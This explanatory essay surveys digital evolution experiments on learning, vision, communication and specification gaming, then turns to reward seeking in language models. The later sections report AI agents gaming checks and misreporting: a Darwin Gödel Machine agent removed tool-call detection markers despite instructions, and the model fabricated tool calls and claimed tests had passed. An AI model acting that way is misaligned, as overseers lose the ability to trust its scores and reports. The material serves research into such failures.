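In an invented example, a trail has 100 cells of food and 40 turns, half of them to the left. An organism's score is the number of food cells it reaches minus the number of empty cells it enters, as a percentage of the food. One organism's genome encodes the meaning of each turn cue. A second uses error recovery. It always tries right first, and if it lands on an empty cell, it steps back and goes left. A third does the same but remembers which cue came before the wrong turn.

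| How often the turn cues change | Fixed response | Error recovery | Learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 100% | 80% | 99% |
| At every birth | Fails | 80% | 99% |
| At every turn | Fails | 80% | 80% |

Only in the middle row does learning come first, and even there error recovery does fairly well.

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, built this middle case in Avida. Associative learning means forming a link between a cue and a response. The simulator assigned the left and right cues two random numbers between 1 and 100 at each organism's birth and kept them fixed for its lifetime, so no organism could inherit their meaning. The ancestor could only reproduce, and offspring's programs ran faster if their parent had scored well on the trail. This was again a rewarded task, although an organism could not sense its own score.

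The researchers ran 50 populations in each of four environments. In three of them, the start of the trail was partly predictable across generations. For example, the first turn was always to the right, or its direction could be predicted from the number of straight cells before it. Organisms completed the trail in 54 of these 150 populations. Of the 54, 42 used error recovery, 11 learned, and one combined error recovery with a memorised opening. Error recovery scored 78–84% and learning scored 97–99%, close to the scores in the invented example.

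In the fourth environment, the first two turns were random. The cues were just as learnable, but none of the 50 populations evolved learning or even got past the first turn. This shows that an environment can favour learning in principle and still offer no path by which it can evolve. Environments with a predictable start rewarded organisms for moving, sensing and turning before they could cope with the rest of the trail.

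Learning built on those simpler abilities. In all 21 lineages that Pontes and colleagues traced, organisms first evolved to move, then to sense, then to navigate by reflex, and only then to learn. The last step could be abrupt. In one lineage, a single mutation made the organism store the current cue after recovering from an error, which raised its score from 81% to 98%. The code for storing a cue had been in the genome for many generations without being useful.

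All 11 learners could learn only once, a strategy Pontes and colleagues call imprinting. Some had ancestors that could relearn, but nothing in their environment required it, and the lineages lost the ability. So the researchers swapped the two turn cues about 85% of the way along each trail and ran 900 more populations. Eighteen of these evolved at least some ability to learn the reversed cues.

### Why learning was rare

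Pontes and colleagues suggest that error recovery is often good enough. A learning program can also take longer to run and break more easily when it mutates, while a short, fast program can reproduce sooner despite making more mistakes. Relearning evolved about as often when they cut each organism's storage from 26 numbers to two, the minimum for the task, so limited memory was not the problem.

A weak advantage can't fully explain why learning rarely evolves. *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) used a simplified trail on which every extra point multiplied fitness by 1.25, so ten fewer mistakes made an organism about nine times as fit (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). Yet consistent learning evolved in only 16 of 200 populations, while 140 settled on error correction. Another 15 evolved learning that worked on some trials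 and failed on others.

They then restarted evolution from saved points along four of the successful lineages. In one lineage, learning evolved in about 8% of restarts from the original ancestor, 20% from step 400, 44% from step 450 and 84% from step 500. Learning had originally appeared in that lineage at step 537. Single mutations caused some of the largest jumps, including mutations that seemed unimportant when they occurred. Four lineages, three of them chosen because they were the shortest, can't show how typical this is. But they suggest that learning is rare largely because few populations happen to reach a genome from which it can evolve easily.

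*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes another Avida experiment, this time without the trail or its score. Organisms had to eat enough to reproduce, and a mutation could add an instruction for attacking others. Predators and prey shared a world and a set of instructions. Prey that evolved alongside predators came to sense their surroundings and respond flexibly. The only pressure was survival, and the result supports the argument that other organisms can create a demand for better behaviour. However, flexible responses to a predator are not necessarily learned, and the designers had supplied the sensing instructions.

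### Internal models and integrated information

An organism that remembers a turn has a tiny model of its path. Several groups have tried to measure how much of the world an evolved network represents. They used "animats", which are simulated animals with a few sensors, internal nodes and motors.

*The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) defines representation as what an agent's internal state reveals about the world beyond what its sensors reveal at that moment. In symbols,

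R = H(W | S) − H(W | S, M),

where W is the state of the relevant features of the world, S is the state of the sensors, M is the internal state, and H is uncertainty in bits.

Suppose a block falls diagonally, and an animat below it must move to catch it. The animat's sensors show that the block is overhead but not whether it is drifting left or right. If both directions are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty, H(W | S), is 1 bit. An internal node that recorded which side the block came from removes this uncertainty, so R is 1 bit. R is zero for a node that only copies the sensor or one that switches on and off at random.

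The networks evolved under selection on a score for sorting objects correctly. The score did not include R, but R rose as the networks improved. Like the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this result suggests that competent behaviour can come with a model of the world. R alone doesn't show that an animat uses the information. Testing that would require wiping the internal nodes and seeing whether performance falls.

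Related experiments measured integrated information, or Φ, which is roughly how much of a network's cause-and-effect structure is lost when the network is divided into independent parts. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, found that Φ rose with fitness. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (2014) extended this work to animats that had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, and found that those whose tasks required more memory evolved higher Φ.

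*How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats in groups* (2020) reports significantly lower Φ in two conditions where an animat's score did not depend on its interactions with others.

However, animats can perform well without high Φ. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, describe animats that had adapted perfectly to their task with a Φ of zero. They think high Φ is usually an advantage because an integrated network can fit more functions into the same number of nodes and connections. If so, the trend is partly due to the experimenters' limit on brain size.

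None of this shows that the animats became conscious. R doesn't measure consciousness, since even a security camera has a positive R when its recording contains information about a visitor who has left the frame. Whether Φ does is more contentious, because integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information. The essay *Consciousness* assumes this theory is true when it cites the animats to explain why consciousness would evolve. The experiments compared Φ with performance but had no independent evidence of experience to check either against.

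### How different tasks produced different eyes

Populations in the Harvard team's world grew larger and steadier when agents could see, but the designers had given the agents their field of view. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) let the eyes evolve.

Their system has two nested loops. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm proposes eye designs. In the inner loop, each agent gets a new neural network and trains by trial and error, with rewards, for up to a million steps. The average reward after training becomes the eye design's fitness. The experimenters therefore specified the goal for both learning and selection. The agents learn during their lives, but the experimenters supplied the learning method.

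Every lineage started with a single eye containing one light receptor. The researchers then ran evolution five times on each of two tasks:

- In **navigation**, agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting walls. They first evolved many single-receptor eyes, somewhat like an insect's compound eye. By generation 50, most had seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each.
- In **detection**, agents had to pick out "food" from similar-looking "poison". They evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each, in a grid of 15 by 15.

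The contrast is partly due to the experiment's design. Because the maze was essentially flat, the researchers let navigating agents add receptors only along the width of an eye. The fair comparison is therefore between the numbers of receptors across the eye, four and 15, which still differ clearly in the expected direction. The difference in the number and placement of eyes doesn't depend on this restriction.

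Another experiment kept the detection eyes and let only the optics evolve. When the pupil was the only part that could change, it shrank almost to a pinhole, which gave a sharp but dim image. After 30 generations, the researchers also let a piece of transparent material in front of the receptors change. Performance dipped at first because the early shapes scattered the light. The material then became slightly convex, and after generation 50 it became a proper lens. A lens can focus light from a wide pupil, so the agents no longer had to choose between sharpness and brightness. The researchers did not score the shape of the lens, but the genome already included a programmable optical element, so evolution only had to shape the material.

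Tiwary and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' networks. Larger networks improved performance only when the eyes also became sharper. Giving agents more past images partly made up for a smaller network. This fits the energy argument against needless brains, since extra processing helps little if the senses provide no extra information.

### Robots that signalled, misled and concealed

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved colonies of ten simulated robots. Each colony lived in an arena with one food source and one poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each moment at the poison. They could also turn on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light earned no points, but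 the points decided which robots reproduced, so this was selection on a score.

Signalling can disadvantage a robot even though emitting light carries no direct penalty, because only eight robots fit around the food. The researchers therefore formed colonies of either ten identical robots or ten unrelated ones, and selected either the best individuals or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations, then repeated everything with the blue lights disabled. This control tests for communication by showing what changes when the signal is blocked.

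When colonies of identical robots were selected as groups, useful signalling evolved in all 20 runs. In 12 runs the robots lit up mainly near the food, and in the other eight mainly near the poison. They approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling runs and avoided it in seven of the eight poison-signalling runs. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197. Yet no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled its colony, and one that changed its response would have gone the wrong way.

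Signals also improved performance in the two mixed combinations. But when unrelated robots competed as individuals, colonies did worse with working lights than without them. Robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs others still approached the light. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling. They suggest that the attraction evolved early, when robots lit up at random and most of the light came from the crowd around the food.

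In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) first forced robots to light up at random. As the robots became better at finding food, blue light became concentrated near it, and other robots evolved to approach the light. The light revealed where the food was, although no robot was signalling its location.

When the researchers let the use of the light evolve, the information it carried about the food peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply until about generation 46. By the end, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food. Some information remained because robots responded less to the light as it became less reliable, so a robot that lit up near food lost less by doing so. Selection against giving the location away therefore weakened before it eliminated the signal, and 11.2% of robots still had their lights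 on more than half the time they were near food.

Here, "deceive" and "conceal" describe only the effects of the robots' behavior. A robot's network had about 30 connections, far too few to represent what another robot believes. Concealment could evolve without any robot understanding it, because robots whose lights drew rivals to the food scored lower and left fewer descendants.

In a later study, *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, simulated robots evolved to tell each other about distant food, much as honeybees do with their waggle dance.

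Communication has also evolved without a score. In *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, two robots reproduce when they come close, and each birth kills a randomly chosen robot. Each robot sends a signal and receives its nearest neighbour's. The populations started without communication and evolved signals that helped robots find mates. Selection came from survival pressure alone, as in medea, where genomes spread only when robots meet. The designers made meeting essential and provided the channel, but they didn't compare the robots or reward them for using the channel.

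### Tool use in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek agents are a useful comparison, although they were trained through reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network to earn more reward. At each moment, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move the boxes and ramps in the arena and lock them in place.

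Hiders learned to barricade themselves with boxes. Seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and hiders learned to lock the ramps away beforehand. Later, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and hiders began to lock the boxes too. No one rewarded agents for touching an object. The tool use was emergent in the same sense as the robots' signals and the step counter, because the experimenters rewarded a result and the agents found an unplanned way to achieve it.

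The experiment is evidence that competition can keep making a simple goal harder to achieve, as the arms-race argument predicts. But people set that goal, so the experiment doesn't test survival pressure alone.

### Results by trait, and how far they transferred

| Trait | Experimenter involvement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of an earlier turn | Rewarded task | Evolved on paths where later cues depended on earlier ones |
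| Step counting | Rewarded task, with no reward for counting | 1 of 50 populations |
| Associative learning | Rewarded task | 11 of 150 populations completed the trail by learning; 0 of 50 when its start was unpredictable |
| Relearning after a swap | Rewarded task | 18 of 900 populations, at least in part |
| Flexible behaviour in prey | Survival pressure alone | Evolved alongside predators |
| Internal representation | Selection on a score | Rose with performance |
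| Eyes | Selection on a score, plus rewarded training | Seven small eyes for navigation, two large ones for detection |
| Signalling about food or poison | Selection on a score | 12 and 8 of 20 runs among identical robots selected by colony |
| Concealing food | Selection on a score | 61.5% of robots never lit up near it |
| Signalling to find mates | Survival pressure alone | Evolved from populations without communication |
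| Tool use in hide-and-seek | Training on a score | Several rounds of strategy and counter-strategy |

Relearning is the clearest case of transfer. In 10 of the 900 populations, organisms could handle any number of swaps on any trail, although their ancestors had met only one swap per lifetime. They also coped when the researchers replaced both cues with new ones. By handling repeated swaps, these organisms pass a modest version of the test for problem-solving in new situations.

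Ordinary learning transferred less well. Where the first turn was always to the right, an organism could store the first turn cue as "right", which fails on a trail that starts with a left turn. Only two of the 11 successful learners could manage trails that started differently. Error recovery, which involved no learning, worked on every trail the researchers tried, so it was usually the more general strategy in this world.

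Floreano and colleagues loaded an evolved genome from their simulated signalling robots into physical robots, which behaved as the simulated ones had, but the arena and the problem were the same. OpenAI gave its hide-and-seek agents new tasks, such as counting objects and building to a plan, and trained them further on each. They did better than agents without hide-and-seek experience on three of five tasks, but the gains were modest.

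All of these successes came on tasks close to the original problem. The relearning organisms could follow new trails with new cues, but they were still following trails, and they needed the same sensors and the same kind of food.

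## Case reports of evolution satisfying the measure and missing the task

In most of the experiments on memory, vision and communication, organisms that scored well had the ability the designers were looking for, but other experiments have produced organisms that scored well without it.

Evolution can miss the task because a program can rank creatures only by something it can measure, such as the distance a creature covers in ten seconds. The distance is a proxy for walking, which is what the experimenter wants. Copying depends only on the proxy, so a creature that covers the distance in some other way leaves as many descendants as one that walks. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of success tends to become corrupted once people are under pressure to raise it.

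"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" notes that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended skill. Suppose a loophole takes two particular mutations and the skill takes six, each mutation occurs in one birth in 1,000, and a partial version of either is useless. One birth in a million then has the whole loophole, but only one in 10¹⁸ has the whole skill. Real skills can usually evolve in steps, but once the loophole has spread, organisms with a clumsy early version of the skill have to compete with others that already exploit the loophole well.

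Evolution is more likely to find a solution that many different settings can produce, as an experiment with light-seeking robots shows. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici expected their two-wheeled robots to steer smoothly towards a lamp. Many evolved to spin their way there, because a huge range of connection strengths produces spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance. Spinning worked well, since the robots still reached the lamp and got stuck in corners less often. The same bias causes trouble when the easier solution satisfies the measure but not the task.

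### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims presented simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Their bodies and neural networks evolved together. Many swam, crawled or hopped convincingly, but *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also points viewers to outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

In the first attempts at walking, the score was a creature's average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving for longer. A taller creature travels further sideways as it topples, so a mutation that lengthens one block can raise the score immediately, while a leg is little use until the creature's network moves it in a suitable rhythm. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse into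 a stable position before the scoring began.

Peter Krcah later ran into two loopholes in a row while trying to evolve jumping. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, but the creatures that achieved them had a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would probably have prevented this, because the head came down as the foot went up.

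### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg evolves repairs for faulty software. It makes many altered versions of a program, runs each on a set of tests, and gives more offspring to the versions that pass more tests. In the talk *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, compares such systems to a child who gets into the bath and objects that "you didn't say I had to wash".

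MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. The deletion gave that program no advantage over its rivals, because they got full marks too. A single accident was enough to make the score useless for the whole population, with no need for gradual selection.

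GenProg's first web-server repair was a less absurd example. The server had a security flaw in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. None of the five tests of normal behaviour used POST, so GenProg fixed the flaw by removing support for POST. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

Weimer recommends checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. This would have caught the sorting failure, but some loopholes are subtler. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, point out that some program can always satisfy an incomplete specification without doing everything users want.

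Whether a repair has missed the task can also depend on the circumstances. Le Goues and colleagues describe a repair that closed a serious vulnerability in a web server but left it unable to replace single characters in text. When they tested the repair on 12,000 past requests, the proportion of replies that changed was not statistically different from zero. If no programmer is available and an attack is likely, losing a rarely used feature may be acceptable.

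### Networks that only alternated

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study how learning a new task can destroy earlier knowledge. Each agent met several objects repeatedly and was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The researchers randomly changed which objects were edible each generation, so agents couldn't inherit knowledge of what to eat. A high score seemed to require learning, as on the Avida trails where the turn cues changed at every birth.

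But the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They appeared to have learned which objects were poisonous without taking in the information needed to tell them apart.

The explanation was that the objects always alternated between food and poison. An agent could therefore do well by eating each object unless the previous one had brought a reward. If the first object was poison, the agent would eat it, eat the food that came next, skip the second poison, and make no more mistakes. The researchers solved the problem by presenting the objects in random order. With equal amounts of food and poison, the rule would then be right only half the time.

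The rule requires memory of the last reward, but the agent never learns which objects are safe, even though its score suggests it does. Researchers who infer learning from a score therefore need a control, such as a shuffled order. In Avida, the lengthened trail served the same purpose and exposed step counting.

### Organisms that stopped copying when tested

The most elaborate case comes from research on Avida at high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* explains that selection at such rates favours the group of related genotypes with the highest average copying rate. A slower organism whose mutants still work well can therefore beat a faster one whose mutants mostly fail. Charles Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the speed that organisms gain by performing rewarded tasks, so he tried to stop them from getting faster.

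After each mutation, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria told Discover (2005).

Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave organisms the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, which let them pass the test and then copy themselves quickly in the main population.

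A likely explanation is that halting on the test inputs did an organism little harm, as long as it rarely met those inputs elsewhere. Once an organism responded this way, the test could no longer detect any improvement, so later mutations that sped up copying would also survive. Ofria's attempt to prevent adaptation had therefore favored organisms that behaved differently in the test.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn the same way as in the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Organisms now used the randomness to perform rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and the survivors then benefited from the task in the main population. The system tested only new mutants, so a lineage that got through once was safe until its next mutation.

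Ofria solved this by tracking copying rates along each lineage instead of relying on a separate test. He removed any organism that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. Slowing down briefly no longer helped an organism, because Ofria was now measuring the copying he wanted to control.

Other Avida researchers used similar filters. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Richard Lenski describes testing every mutation before allowing it, to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations contribute to long-term adaptation. If organisms in such an experiment evolved to halt during the test, beneficial mutations would get past the filter, and the researchers could credit their effects to neutral or harmful ones.

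### Three different faults

These cases have different causes and remedies. Some result from a **mis-stated goal**, where the simulator works as intended but the score rewards something other than what the experimenter wanted. Sims's falling creatures obeyed the simulated gravity, and the empty list was in order. The remedy is to change the score or the conditions under which organisms earn it.

Others exploit a **simulator bug**. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the physics calculations built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. Lehman and colleagues describe several more:

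| Intended skill | What evolved | Why it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jumping | Creatures that knocked two of their own corners together and shot into the air | The collision code handled such contacts wrongly |
| Moving across the ground with a soft body | Bodies of only a few cells that vibrated along | The simulator used longer time steps for small bodies, so they sank into the ground and it pushed them out |
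| Braking a landing aircraft gently | Controllers that applied enormous force | Numbers too large to store rolled over to zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle stop |
| Winning at five-in-a-row | A player that made its first move extremely far away | Opposing programs enlarged the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed |

Correcting the code fixes a bug, but a bug isn't always easy to distinguish from a mis-stated goal. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model to score each arrangement. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the physics model hadn't ruled this out, but both were describing the same fault because the algorithm's scores came from that model.

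Ofria's organisms showed **sensitivity to being tested**, meaning that they behaved differently in the test than elsewhere. This makes the failure harder to notice. Anyone watching Sims's creatures could see them fall over, but an observer of Avida's test environment would have seen only organisms that failed to copy themselves. Such sensitivity isn't always a failure, since the Z80 programs that halted early only during their test still did the required arithmetic.

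None of these cases requires intention, although researchers often describe the organisms as cheating or playing dead. An organism that halts on certain numbers only has to respond to those numbers. It has no information about Ofria or the purpose of the test. Mutation produced many variants, and the ones that Ofria's check missed left descendants. This may not fully explain reward seeking in language models, which can reason about how a score works.

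### How often does this happen?

Case reports are good evidence that these failures happen, and often of how they happen. For example, when Ofria removed the fixed inputs, halting in response to them stopped being useful and a different strategy replaced it. But we can't use case reports to estimate what proportion of experiments go wrong.

Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Some of the 32 describe failures, while others describe parallels with biology or valid solutions that exceeded expectations. Researchers had little reason to send in an experiment that went as planned, so the collection probably makes surprises look more common than they are.

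Other biases work in the opposite direction. Researchers often fix a loophole and publish only the final, successful experiment. The collection also includes only loopholes that somebody noticed, usually because the results looked suspicious. Krcah saw a nearly tenfold improvement, and Ofria saw copying rates rise when they should have stayed level. A loophole that raised scores by a believable amount might never be noticed.

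Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". They may be right, and their experience of the field is some evidence for it, but the stories alone don't establish a rate. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but a survey would still miss the failures nobody noticed.

It would be more informative to check whether each result from a defined set of runs does the intended task. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined repairs from GenProg and similar systems and separated plausible repairs from correct ones. Such a study can measure a failure rate, though only for the systems and programs it covers.

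### Removing the fitness function

Under survival pressure alone, there is no proxy score to exploit. A tall creature benefits from falling over only if the fall brings it food or a mate, and in that case falling over is a real way of surviving in its world.

Removing the score prevents organisms from satisfying the measure while missing the task, but only because it removes both the measure and the task. An engineer who needs a sorting program can't get one by deleting the tests, because nothing would then favour programs that sort.

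Evolution can also exploit errors in the simulated physics. In early versions of Polyworld, parents didn't have to give any of their own energy to their offspring, so every birth created energy from nothing. Populations evolved that stayed in one place, where agents mated, fought, and ate one another's remains. After Yaeger made parents supply the energy, this way of life appeared only occasionally, mostly near the corners of the world. Staying together also made it easy to find a mate, and such groups still formed when dead agents left no food.

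Christoph Adami told O'Neill that early overnight runs of Avida also took strange paths "not because the world dictated it, but because some bug dictated it". Even a rule that works as written can have unplanned effects. The Tierra creature that requested twice the memory it needed received twice the processor time, although Tierra did not score its creatures.

In a simulated world without a fitness score, a bug is a difference between the rules the designer wrote and the rules the designer intended. The organisms adapt to the rules as written, so their adaptations are genuine, but a researcher can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a behaviour that depends on energy created from nothing is poor evidence about what would evolve where energy is conserved.

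A designer can also reintroduce a proxy into a system that has no fitness function. Suppose the designer runs a hundred such worlds, keeps the ten with the highest measured neural complexity, and starts the next hundred from their populations. The designer is now selecting for measured complexity, even though no individual world has a fitness function. In Polyworld, direct selection for neural complexity produced agents that spun in circles, and selection among whole worlds could favour equally useless behaviour. The designer can avoid this by measuring complexity in every world without using the results to decide which ones continue.

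## Reward seeking in AI models selected by score

Language models learn about tests and scores from the large amount people have written about both, whereas the Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves in Ofria's test had no information about what the test was for. Developers also train the models partly by scoring what they do, so a model could learn to work out what will score well and do that, even where its developers wanted something else.

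### How training resembles natural selection

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

In simple cases this works just like natural selection. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some reinforcement learning methods take the form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types of organism spread. If behaviour i has probability pᵢ and earns reward rᵢ, and the average reward is r̄, then

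dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

In biology, pᵢ is a type's share of the population and rᵢ is its fitness. Either way, whatever does better than average becomes more common.

Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 90% of attempts, for an average reward of 0.5, and exploits a loophole in the other 10%, for a reward of 1. Each round of training multiplies the probability of a behaviour by its reward divided by the average reward across all attempts. The odds of exploiting the loophole then double every round, and the loophole's share of attempts rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%.

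The Price equation, which *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) applies to digital organisms, separates this effect from other causes of change:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is a trait, w is fitness, and a bar means an average. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change during copying, for example through mutation. In the invented example, z is 1 for an attempt that uses the loophole and 0 for one that doesn't. The average reward is 0.55 and the covariance is 0.1 × 1 − 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.045, so selection raises the loophole's share by 0.045/0.55, or about 8 percentage points, in the first round. The second term is zero because the example assumes training has no side effects.

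In a real network, strengthening one behaviour can change others, because different behaviours depend on the same weights. Training also differs from evolution in how it finds improvements. Mutation changes a genome at random, but reinforcement learning usually calculates a gradient, an estimate of how a small change to each weight would affect the reward. It then adjusts all the weights in the direction that should raise the reward.

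Training selects models by their score on a grader that the developers write. The models don't have to find food, avoid death or reproduce. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) argues that selection continues after training, since a customer may give the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an agent that breaks a rule. In both cases, people still decide what counts as success.

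Variation comes from the model's own attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that rewards can act only on what a model tries. If the model in the invented example had never tried the loophole, the loophole's share would have stayed at zero. Early differences can also grow, because the factor pᵢ in the replicator equation means that a behaviour with a probability of 10% initially gains ten times as much per round as an equally rewarded one at 1%. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model's habits before reinforcement learning can therefore affect which of several high-scoring behaviours it ends up with.

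### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems combine language models with a population and an archive, which makes them more like the programs in earlier sections. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

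Each agent is a program that gives a language model tools and instructions. The language model itself, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the work, never changes. The system starts with one simple agent and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code.
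3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents' new abilities included editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and choosing the best of several attempts at a problem.

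The gains extended beyond the test used for selection. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues switched both SWE-bench agents to a newer language model, the original scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

As in Avida, some apparent setbacks led to better results later. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent did worse than the version with an archive.

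But the same method produced an agent that defeated the test used to score it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lot of text to process, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. For example, it might report that a program had passed its tests when nobody had run them. Zhang and colleagues had the system try to solve this problem.

To detect fabricated tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the record of each real call. A model that imitated this record would reproduce the markers in its own text, where a checking program could find them. An agent could score up to 2 points on each of three tasks, with up to 1 point for avoiding fabricated calls and the rest for using tools throughout.

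After 150 rounds, one agent had an average score of 1.67 and had legitimately reduced the problem of fabricated tool calls, partly by removing them from the output. Another had a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still fabricate tool calls, but the checking program could no longer detect them.

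It is hard to say whether the agent removed the markers to raise its score. It could not see the checking program, and a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. As with the program that deleted GenProg's answer files, the edit could have brought a perfect score whatever the reason for it. However, Zhang and colleagues found that such hacks were more frequent when agents could see the checking code. A language model that writes its own modifications can use that information, unlike a random mutation.

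*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This may help it find agents that lead to better ones, but it wouldn't have exposed the missing markers, because descendants would inherit the same deletion and score just as well.

The Darwin Gödel Machine used fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining its archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. This gives them more ways to improve but makes it more important to prevent them from accessing the scoring code. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) now includes tests for "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory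 and tools.

### Does a model follow what it believes its grader rewards?

A model can exploit a faulty score without any information about the grader, as Sims's creatures did when they fell over. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward seeking" only for models that represent the grader in some way and whose behaviour depends on what they believe the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want.

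Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another, while in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the models had no example to imitate.

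The researchers gave each copy ordinary coding tasks and counted how often it used a given feature. If R₁ is the rate when the documents say the grader prefers that feature and R₂ is the rate when they say the grader prefers the alternative, the measure is

Δ = ln(R₁/(1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂/(1 − R₂)).

A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader. The logarithms make it possible to compare common features with rare ones.

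The opposing preference is essential because, in early trials, the documents described only one authority and models assumed that the others would agree with it, so a model seeking to please users might adopt the grader's style. To check the improved method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

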